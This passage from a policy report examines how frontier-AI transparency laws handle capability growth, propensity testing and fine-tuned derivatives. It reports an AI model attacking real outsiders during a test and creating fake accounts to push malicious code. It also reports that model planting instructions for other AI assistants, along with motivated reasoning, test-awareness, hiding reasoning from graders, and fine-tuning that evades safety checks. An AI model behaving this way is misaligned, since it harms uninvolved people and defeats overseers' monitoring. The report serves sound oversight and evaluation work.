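| 196.5 days | 1.4× | 1.9× | 3.6× |

On the middle estimate, the best agents can handle tasks 1.6 times as long by the time the next quarterly summary is due, and nearly seven times as long by the next yearly framework review.

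The gain from one model to the next can be larger than the trend predicts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours. That is 2.4 times as long, whereas the trend predicts 1.5 times. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the real gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March considered that forecast much too conservative.

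All these figures compare different models, so they measure how fast the frontier moves, not how much one model gains after release. They apply best to internal use, because a company can retrain or replace the models its staff use at any time during a quarter. A released model whose weights stay the same can improve only through more computing power, better software and new methods, and will probably improve more slowly. To measure that improvement, testers would have to rerun the same tasks on the same model months later, with newer software and a larger budget.

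### How long a new danger can go unreported

Suppose a model crosses a danger threshold at a random time between two reports. If the reports are T months apart, the next one is due an average of T/2 months after the crossing. But the company needs time to write the report. If it finishes testing L months before it files, a crossing after the tests won't appear until the following report, and the average delay becomes T/2 + L. The table assumes L is one month and uses the 130.8-day doubling time.

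| Interval between reports | Average delay | Longest delay | Growth during the average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 4 months | 1.5× |
| 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | 1.9× |
| 12 months | 7 months | 13 months | 3.1× |

These delays apply only if the company tests for the danger every time and the test works. The first row describes the states' quarterly summaries, though a lower row applies to a company that arranges a longer schedule. The second row describes the European updates. No regime relies on a yearly report to reveal a model's new abilities, but the last row shows roughly how long a framework could keep an outdated threshold or safeguard.

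Frequent releases shorten the wait between reports, because a company that brings out a new model every two or three months has to publish a transparency report each time, provided the model is above the size threshold. The wait is likely to be longest for an older model still on sale, because the company will be focused on the newer model and will write its next report about that one.

A company could also leave a margin for growth. The Code requires a Model Report to detail the safety margins used in judging a model's risks acceptable. If the next report is six months away and the model's abilities might grow with the trend, its safeguards should still be adequate for tasks 2.6 times as long as those it can do now.

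### Ten small changes

Suppose a company's framework treats an upgrade as substantial if it lengthens the tasks the model can do by at least 10%. The company ships ten upgrades of 9% each without publishing a new transparency report. If the gains multiply, the model can now do tasks 2.37 times as long (1.09¹⁰). If the gains only add, because some of the upgrades fix the same weaknesses, it can still do tasks 90% longer.

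A company could leave its progress unreported without acting in bad faith. On METR's trend, capabilities improve by about 8% every two weeks. A company that updates its model that often, as many software companies do, could therefore keep up with the frontier indefinitely without ever making a "substantial" modification. A competitor that released the same improvements all at once would have to report them.

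Kwon and Casper expect the problem to be worse for internal models, because customers want a stable version while a company's own staff can work with a model that changes every day. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March the system may be much more capable, although the company has judged every change immaterial. The company may also have split the system into several variants that are developing in different directions, even though it assessed only the original.

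They criticise the laws for treating a changing system like a finished product. A fixed schedule is too slow, and a trigger based on material change depends on the developer's own judgement. They credit the European Code with tying reassessment to changes in what a model can do, but a signatory can still consider each change separately. The six-monthly update should capture the cumulative change in a signatory's leading models on the market, but a model the company keeps for internal use may have no Model Report to update.

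Kwon and Casper analyse legal texts and do not measure how fast any internal model changes. Judging by the growth figures, the problem seems real but limited over a single quarter, when the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.6. It would be serious over a year without a proper reassessment.

### What task length does not measure

A doubling in task length may not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range the relationship was close to linear, so the growth figures are more meaningful for today's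 models, whose horizons are several hours or more.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, often from only a few attempts, and estimates the time where nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. Even with a 10% change, growth over three months would be between about 1.55 and 1.7 times.

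The horizons are less reliable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If a law set a threshold at a horizon of 10 hours, a model measured at that level might really be at 4 hours or 23. An error of that size would shift the date when the trend crosses the threshold by about five months. METR's measure is therefore better suited to choosing how often companies report than to deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

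Progress on software tasks is also weak evidence of progress on work that requires judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that can complete much longer programming tasks may not be much better at choosing a research direction, and the figures do not measure its knowledge of virology.

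### Counting changes from the last report

A law could catch a series of small changes by comparing each new version with the one in the last report instead of with the version before it. If it required a new report whenever a model's horizon had grown by 50% since the last report, the fifth of the ten upgrades would trigger one. On METR's trend, a report would be due about every 77 days. A threshold of 25% would require one about every six weeks, and a threshold of 100% about every four months.

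Larger differences are also easier to measure. Suppose a company runs 200 test tasks and the model passes half of them. The standard error of the difference between two such runs is about 5 percentage points, so the company could honestly fail to notice a 3-point gain from a single upgrade. It could hardly miss the 30-point gain from ten such upgrades.

Kwon and Casper suggest several kinds of triggers, including demonstrated capabilities, new kinds of tasks, new high-stakes applications and patterns of worrying incidents. They warn that companies might train models to pass the evaluations and that officials would have to keep revising the criteria. Changes in tools and permissions are harder to game than test scores, because a company either gave the model access to its training code or did not.

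### Testing at set amounts of compute

Developers could also repeat tests after a fixed increase in compute. The Code already requires signatories to set points for lighter evaluations, which they can define by training compute, inference compute, time or the model's permissions, but it lets them choose how far apart those points are. A law could instead require a test each time the compute allowed per task doubled. Going from a million tokens per task to a billion would then require about ten tests, and an auditor could check the numbers from the company's records.

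Requiring a new report after each set increase in compute would work well for gains from extra inference compute and long periods of further training, but it would miss most gains from better tools and users' discoveries. As training methods become more efficient, the same amount of training compute would also produce larger gains each year, so regulators would have to keep lowering the increase that triggers a report.

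### Independent tests after release

Outsiders who test a released model repeatedly can catch improvements that its developer had no part in. They can use the newest agent software, spend as much on computing as a well-funded attacker would, and try methods that users have published. METR already tests public models, but its capacity is limited, so it sometimes publishes results well after a release and skips some models. Repeating the tests every few months would take much more staff and computing. Outsiders also can't test an internal-only model unless its developer lets them.

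The cost of testing rises with the length of the tasks. If three experts each spend 100 hours on a task at an assumed $100 an hour, measuring the human time for it costs $30,000, and a set of 50 such tasks costs $1.5 million. Each time the horizon doubles, testers need tasks twice as long, which cost twice as much. On METR's trend, the cost rises nearly sevenfold a year. Testers can save money by estimating the human times, but this makes the results less certain, as is already happening with the longest tasks.

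Tests also stop measuring improvement once models pass nearly all of their tasks. METR wrote in January that relatively few of its test tasks were still too hard for the latest models, and Charnock and colleagues say that two benchmarks for coding and AI research may be close to the same point. Reporting rules that depend on such scores can then stop working. If a model already passes 97% of the tasks, its score can rise by only 3 points, so a rule that requires a report after a 20-point gain will never apply again, however much the model improves.

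METR's longer tasks help for now, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Open-ended tasks such as designing an evaluation need people to grade them, which makes frequent testing slower and more expensive. Under the Code, but not the state laws, a material improvement in evaluation methods can itself be grounds for updating a Model Report. If a company's case for acceptable risk rested on a test that its model had since saturated, a harder test could oblige the company to reassess that case.

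Charnock and colleagues want companies to report benchmark scores for their internal models at least every 90 days. They acknowledge that the more complex tests need a lot of computing and careful preparation, but companies already run them for new releases. Companies could sensibly run automated tests that need little computing whenever the accumulated changes reach a set limit, while independent testers run the more complex ones once or twice a year.

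The accumulated changes are easiest to check if the company keeps a log of them. Kwon and Casper suggest auditable records of modifications, evaluations and incidents, and note that regulators or auditors would need enough expertise to interpret them. Developers already need much of this information to manage their software, so keeping the log should cost far less than another round of tests. From 2028, auditors in Illinois could use such a log to see how much a model had changed since its last transparency report.

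## Behavioural tendencies that developers do not test for

A log of changes can show that a model has gained new tools or a larger computing budget, but not what the model will tend to do with them. Tests for such tendencies are newer than tests for dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, calls the newer tests "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*.

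### Why propensities are harder to report

A single success establishes a capability, so a developer can report in one sentence that its model can break into a particular practice network. A tendency such as lying takes more to report, because one lie shows only that the model sometimes lies. A useful report would also have to state how often it lies, and that changes with the situation. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research's account of tests before the model's release in 2025, reports that GPT-5's rate of deception depended significantly on the goals in its standing instructions, for example on whether they gave it one goal above all others.

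A model's overall rate of some behaviour, p, is an average over the situations it meets:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here each w is the share of uses that fall into one kind of situation, and the p next to it is the rate of the behaviour in that situation. A developer can measure the rates for situations it has thought of, but it often knows the shares only roughly, and customers keep finding uses that nobody planned for.

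Someone also has to think of a behaviour before anyone can test for it. Capability tests start from things attackers are known to want, such as a working exploit or help with a pathogen. Tests for what a model might do unprompted have no such starting point. During one of UK AISI's tests, a model attacked strangers on the internet. The institute's job is to look for such risks, but it said the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", The Record reported.

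### What the regimes require

None of the three state laws requires a developer to test for particular tendencies. They come closest by including evasion of the developer's or user's control among the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, and by allowing a model's deception of its developer to count as a critical safety incident. A large developer's framework must therefore address loss of control, but the developer chooses the tests.

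A developer could test only whether its model is able to evade control, reasoning that if the model clearly isn't, it hardly matters whether it would try. That argument was reasonable for weak models, but it is hard to make for the strongest ones since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In an August 2026 statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", its main document on catastrophic risk. OpenAI said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. California can enforce that requirement only if OpenAI writes it into the framework.

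The European Code is much more specific. It defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". The ten propensities it lists are:

- "misalignment with human intent";
- "misalignment with human values";
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways;
- a tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or obscure sources;
- discriminatory bias;
- unreliable performance;
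- "lawlessness", meaning conduct without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legal interests;
- harmful resistance to goal modification, pursuit of goals, or power-seeking;
- collusion with other AI systems;
- poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems.

Signatories have to consider these tendencies when they identify risks, but the Code doesn't prescribe a test for each. Their evaluations must assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" lets a company rely mostly on capability tests. More usefully, the evaluations must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours", a requirement with no equivalent in any state law.

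System cards often go beyond what the states require. The one for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic wrote in the card that the model was its best-aligned so far but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of its models. Both can be true. If a new model breaks rules a third as often as the old one but does ten times as much unsupervised work, it commits more than three times as many violations, and a more capable model can do more damage with each.

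The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that nearly all the severe incidents in the card involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic wrote that reckless and deceptive behaviours in the final model "do not appear to be completely absent". That disclosure is candid, but a competitor that tested only whether its model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, and summarised those results, might also comply with the state laws.

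For models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose scores on misalignment tests, how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and how faithfully its written reasoning reflects what it does. Without the last two, it is difficult to know how far to trust the misalignment scores.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion p of cases. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

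(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A model with that failure rate would still pass all 3,000 about one time in 20.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Events in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| **3,000** | **1 in 1,000** | **10,000** |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
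| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. At an assumed $10 per test, the 3,000 tests cost $30,000. Lowering the bound to one event in ten million uses would cost $300 million. The cost would be much lower for short chats and could be much higher for agents that work for hours.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If 5% of uses are long tasks in which the permitted route is blocked, and the model breaks the rules in a tenth of those, ten million uses would produce 50,000 violations. A developer that tested only short tasks could truthfully report no violations in 3,000 tests, and would estimate a maximum of 10,000 violations across the same ten million uses.

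Many propensity tests instead overestimate how often a behaviour occurs, because their designers deliberately build scenarios that encourage it. A 20% rate in such a test does not mean that a fifth of customers will see the behaviour. To forecast that share, the developer would need to know how often customers create similar situations. A transparency report could at least give the number of runs and distinct scenarios, and explain how the company chose the scenarios. The state laws do not require any of this information.

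### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. It ran this challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

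Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The tendency was therefore not rare in this situation. Ten runs of the same kind would have had a 90% chance of revealing it, but a developer could have run thousands of tests of other kinds without seeing it.

In the most serious run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. The institute found no real-world harm.

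Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the episode for UK AISI, using software that imitated the internet. A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so on a long task it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer.

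With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still went ahead with the attack in every run. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% is a bad rate for violating an explicit prohibition.

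A developer that examined this propensity by questioning the model would therefore have got reassuring answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and behaviour depended on the exact question, and was clear in three models when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

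Mythos 5 often produced poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. Another was that the year was 2026, which was the actual year. Järviniemi and colleagues found only errors that favoured continuing, and they call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task, but they had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

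To test whether the behaviour was limited to one episode, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, two to five times each.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
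| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 3/n rule gives upper bounds of 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5, the two models that never showed the behaviour. But the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios. If a model always responded the same way to a given scenario, there would be only 100 independent tests, and the bound would be 3% for both.

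The last column also gives a reason to doubt GPT-5.5's zero, which may reflect a lack of skill more than restraint. The model mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, and it sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders. OpenAI's later, more capable models tried to deliver the code in 7% and 32% of runs. A report that gave only the zero would have been accurate but a poor guide to the next model's behaviour.

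### Models that recognise a test

Opus 5.5 may have a clean record because it suspected it was being tested. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the scenarios were tests of alignment, meaning whether they would stay within their limits. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the testers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't determine whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how much of the improvement came from training.

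Evaluation awareness can make tests underestimate the danger, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. If a model recognised 80% of the tests and behaved well in all of those for that reason, only 60 of 300 clean runs would be informative, and the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour would rise from 1% to 5%.

A related belief can instead make a test overestimate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack on the assumption that nobody can get hurt. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and the other models in less than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July episode with Astra, but for this reason left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

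Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model called the situation a simulation, because models can also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 said that a real person was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found a model reasoning as if it were in a simulation in 0.76% of its genuine internal traffic.

Test awareness is hard to measure because testers mostly rely on what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI describes cases late in reinforcement learning where a model's reasoning about graders and rewards had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was in an alignment test. Recognising a test also may not improve a model's behaviour. The model may correctly conclude that the test is about safety but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obeying every instruction,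 including dangerous ones.

Some models also consider how a test or training exercise will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes this behaviour, which the researchers noticed at Apollo Research while reading transcripts of standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke the behaviour.

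In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals, and act on them after release, though Højmark and Newman did not find that GLM-5.3 does this. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning, and they want researchers to study models throughout training as well as at the end.

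They also urge any developer that finds such reasoning to disclose it publicly, which no state law would clearly require. In California, the reasoning would not be a critical safety incident because it is not in itself deception of the developer. Under the Code, a signatory might have to address it in a Model Report, because resistance to goal modification is on the list of propensities.

### Good scores through training on the test

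Developers use tests to improve their models as well as to report on them, and the two purposes can conflict. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

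The team generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on transcripts in which an assistant behaved properly. The table shows how much less the model misbehaved on the original test after this training.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
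| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The models trained on similar dilemmas did not improve on separate automated audits of other kinds of misbehaviour. Anyone who saw only the fall from 22% to 1% would have thought the models much safer than they were. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

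In the advice data, the user has the ethical problem and the assistant helps them think it through. These conversations look much less like the test, but training on them worked as well on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment. The improvement depended on careful answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

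Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the synthetic dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A company could truthfully publish that near-zero rate in a system card. To interpret it, readers would need to know whether the company had trained the model on similar cases, and no regime expressly requires companies to disclose this. One sentence beside each score would be enough, and would be unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

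### Ways to find untested tendencies

In an automated audit, one AI model invents situations, simulates the user and the tools, and probes another model over many turns, while a third model classifies what happened. UK AISI ran its 100 scenarios with a version of Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for such audits. An audit can cover far more situations than a human team could write, and the auditing model can follow up on anything odd. Anthropic says these tools measure common failures such as deception and flattery, but that the success of alignment research is still enormously hard to measure.

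Auditors can also miss misconduct. UK AISI used Claude Opus 5 both to run the scenarios and to classify the results, so it could have missed any kind of misconduct that Opus 5 doesn't recognise, in every model it tested. The institute built its scenarios after the July incident, when it knew what to look for. An audit with vaguer instructions might discover something new, but its results are harder to turn into a rate, since nobody knows how often the invented situations occur in real life. As models get better at spotting fabricated tools, auditors will have to make the tools more realistic.

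Interpretability research studies the numerical activity that produces a model's answers, so it can in principle reveal things the model doesn't write down. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but left this out of its written notes. Researchers can also look for the internal pattern associated with "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently.

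Patterns in a model's internal activity are hard to interpret. A pattern linked to concealment may be active because the model is planning to hide something, or because the user has asked for a spy story. Researchers also tend to find the concepts they search for, and if they find no sign of a tendency, they may have looked for the wrong pattern. For now, interpretability is more useful for explaining a suspicious episode than for certifying that there are none. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have unless the developer grants it.

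Studying real conversations comes closest to solving the problem of unrepresentative tests. A tendency that appears in one conversation in 1,000 will probably produce about 100 examples in a sample of 100,000. Companies can study such a sample without staff reading private conversations. A model summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see only the groups that include enough different users.

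That last safeguard hides rare events, which may be the ones that matter. Searching for specific misconduct avoids this but produces false alarms. If a monitor catches 90% of 100 real cases and wrongly flags 1% of about 100,000 others, a person or another model has to find the 90 real cases among about 1,090 flagged. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no records. Any misconduct the developer does find has already happened to a customer.

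In July 2026, Anthropic announced three intrusions, but the scan behind the announcement had left out a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion in those tests, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search of the company's test and training records that followed. A first pass over about 481 million transcripts selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known intrusions again and no others as serious.

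That result is reassuring and much stronger than any set of tests could provide, but it depends on how many real cases the monitor detects. If the monitor detects only a fraction s of them, the upper bound after a search of n records that finds none is 3/(n × s), so missing half of the cases doubles the bound. Motivated reasoning could cause the monitor to miss more. In an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably have raised no alarm, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable.

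Privacy is a much weaker objection to searching usage records when the users are the company's own employees and agents. Developers could search all of these records, including those from models they never release. The quarterly reports to the states would be much better if they summarised what developers searched for, how many records they searched and what they found.

Developers could also pool what they know. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had entered outside systems, and OpenAI had begun publishing a series of misalignment reports. Anthropic has published case studies of models from several developers that sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. A regulator could compile such behaviours into a common list. Companies would not have to test for every behaviour on it,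 but for each one they would have to state whether they had tested for it, in how many scenarios and with what result, and whether they had trained their models on similar cases.

The European Code offers a starting point because it can already require a signatory to reconsider its Model Report after a near miss involving a similar model. A pooled list, however, would contain only what somebody has already seen and admitted. Companies would also train on the list, with the results that Kutasov and colleagues found, unless an independent body kept some scenarios secret and replaced them regularly.

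### The objection that no list is complete

Critics of a mandatory test list can point out that it will always omit something, and that companies may stop looking for problems once they have run every test on it. Kutasov and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in which a model might misbehave.

Testers could vary conditions systematically, though, by changing the length of the task, the model's access to the internet, the obstacle in its way, the people it could affect, and how closely anyone is watching. With four settings for each of these five conditions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Running 300 varied scenarios in each would take about 307,000 tests and cost about $3 million at $10 per test, which a large developer can afford. If the behaviour never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would be 1% in each combination. These tests would very likely have included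 the situation in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger, which was a long task with internet access and no permitted way forward.

A minimum list would still miss any condition that nobody thought to vary, and it would reveal little about a model that can distinguish tests from real use. These limits are good reasons to add open-ended testing and searches of real use, but they don't justify having no list. Without one, a company can omit even the behaviours that its competitors have already reported.

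Developers can also limit the harm from tendencies they haven't found. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. The same applies to agents working inside a company. Their developer can list every system they can reach, though not everything they might do, and a regulator could ask for that list alongside the test results.

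## Fine-tuned and open-weight versions made by others

A developer tests the version of a model that it releases, but other people can then retrain it, and the result may behave quite differently. None of the four regimes normally requires anyone to report on these derivative models, even when thousands of people use them.

### How derivative models arise

Most derivatives come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts, or a hobbyist might train it to stop refusing requests. Fine-tuning often leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix W with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. With the adapter, the layer multiplies its input by W + BA instead, where B has 5,000 rows and r columns, and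 A has r rows and 5,000 columns. The adapter contains 320,000 numbers if r = 32, which is 1.3% as many as W, and 10,000 if r = 1.

Customers fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service. They upload examples, and the developer's computers train and run the altered model. The developer therefore has the training data, the new weights and, unless a contract forbids it, a log of how the customer uses the result. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own or rented machines, and its developer finds out only if that person publishes the result.

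Merging combines the weights of two or more models that share a design, for instance by averaging them, and needs hardly any training. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. If the student's maker collects those outputs through a hosted service, the teacher's developer has a record of the requests, though they may look like ordinary heavy use.

| Method | What the original developer can see | What outsiders can see |
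|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning through a hosted service** | Training data, altered weights, usage logs | How the customer's product behaves |
| **Fine-tuning or merging downloaded weights** | Only what the modifier publishes | The same |
| **Distilling a hosted teacher** | Requests to the teacher, but not the student's training | The student, if its maker releases it |
| **Distilling a downloaded teacher** | Only what the student's maker publishes | The same |

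Even a developer with full records can miss a harmful fine-tune. In a 2024 paper cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on data in which each example looked harmless. The resulting model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and neither inspecting the data nor running safety tests detected the problem.

### The modifier's position under state law

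SB 53 requires only frontier developers to report on a "substantially modified" model, and it defines frontier developers as those that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of computing. A firm that fine-tunes another company's model will almost never have used that much. New York and Illinois adopted the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. It does not list fine-tuning among these activities, which may be why Cooley tells companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether they qualify as frontier developers.

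The definitions may allow a frontier model to have no frontier developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 9.6×10²⁵ operations and releases the weights, and a second company trains it further with 5×10²⁴. The total is 1.01×10²⁶, just above the threshold. The first company used too little computing to qualify as a frontier developer, and the second supplied only about a twentieth of the total. On the more natural reading, neither company has to report, though a court might count the original run toward the second company's total because the law adds later changes to the original training.

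Fine-tuning through a hosted service is less clear. The original developer does the training on its own computers and supplies the altered model, so it is arguably deploying a modified version of its own frontier model. Whether the change is "substantial" depends on the test in the developer's framework, which could exclude all customers' fine-tunes. Some exclusion is sensible, because a company with 10,000 fine-tuning customers can't publish 10,000 transparency reports. It could still report how many fine-tunes it hosts, how it screens the training data and how often it has refused a job.

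The original developer keeps some responsibility for what others make from its model. Releasing weights counts as deployment, so a large developer that assesses the catastrophic risks of a release should consider what people are likely to turn the model into, though none of the laws specifies how thoroughly.

### The European one-third guideline

In Europe, a company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the new model, with a provider's duties. Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess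 the risks.

An ordinary fine-tune is nowhere near that line. Take the earlier example of a model with 200 billion active parameters that took 9.6×10²⁵ operations to train. A third of that is 3.2×10²⁵. A customer fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens:

C = 6 × (2×10¹¹) × (3×10⁶) = 3.6×10¹⁸

This is about one nine-millionth of the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% efficiency, the computing costs about $5, compared with about $45 million to reach the threshold.

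| Modification | Training tokens | Operations | Fraction of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with another model | None | Almost none | Almost none |
| **6,000 examples** | **3 million** | **3.6×10¹⁸** | **1 in 8.9 million** |
| A large company's archive | 1 billion | 1.2×10²¹ | 1 in 27,000 |
| Heavy retraining | 1 trillion | 1.2×10²⁴ | 1 in 27 |
| The line itself | 27 trillion | 3.2×10²⁵ | 1 |

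A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3×10²⁴. That is roughly a tenth of the usual threshold for this model, but even the heavy retraining in the table stays below it.

The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It also says that modifiers should become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. This aim is reasonable because many small firms fine-tune models for routine, harmless purposes.

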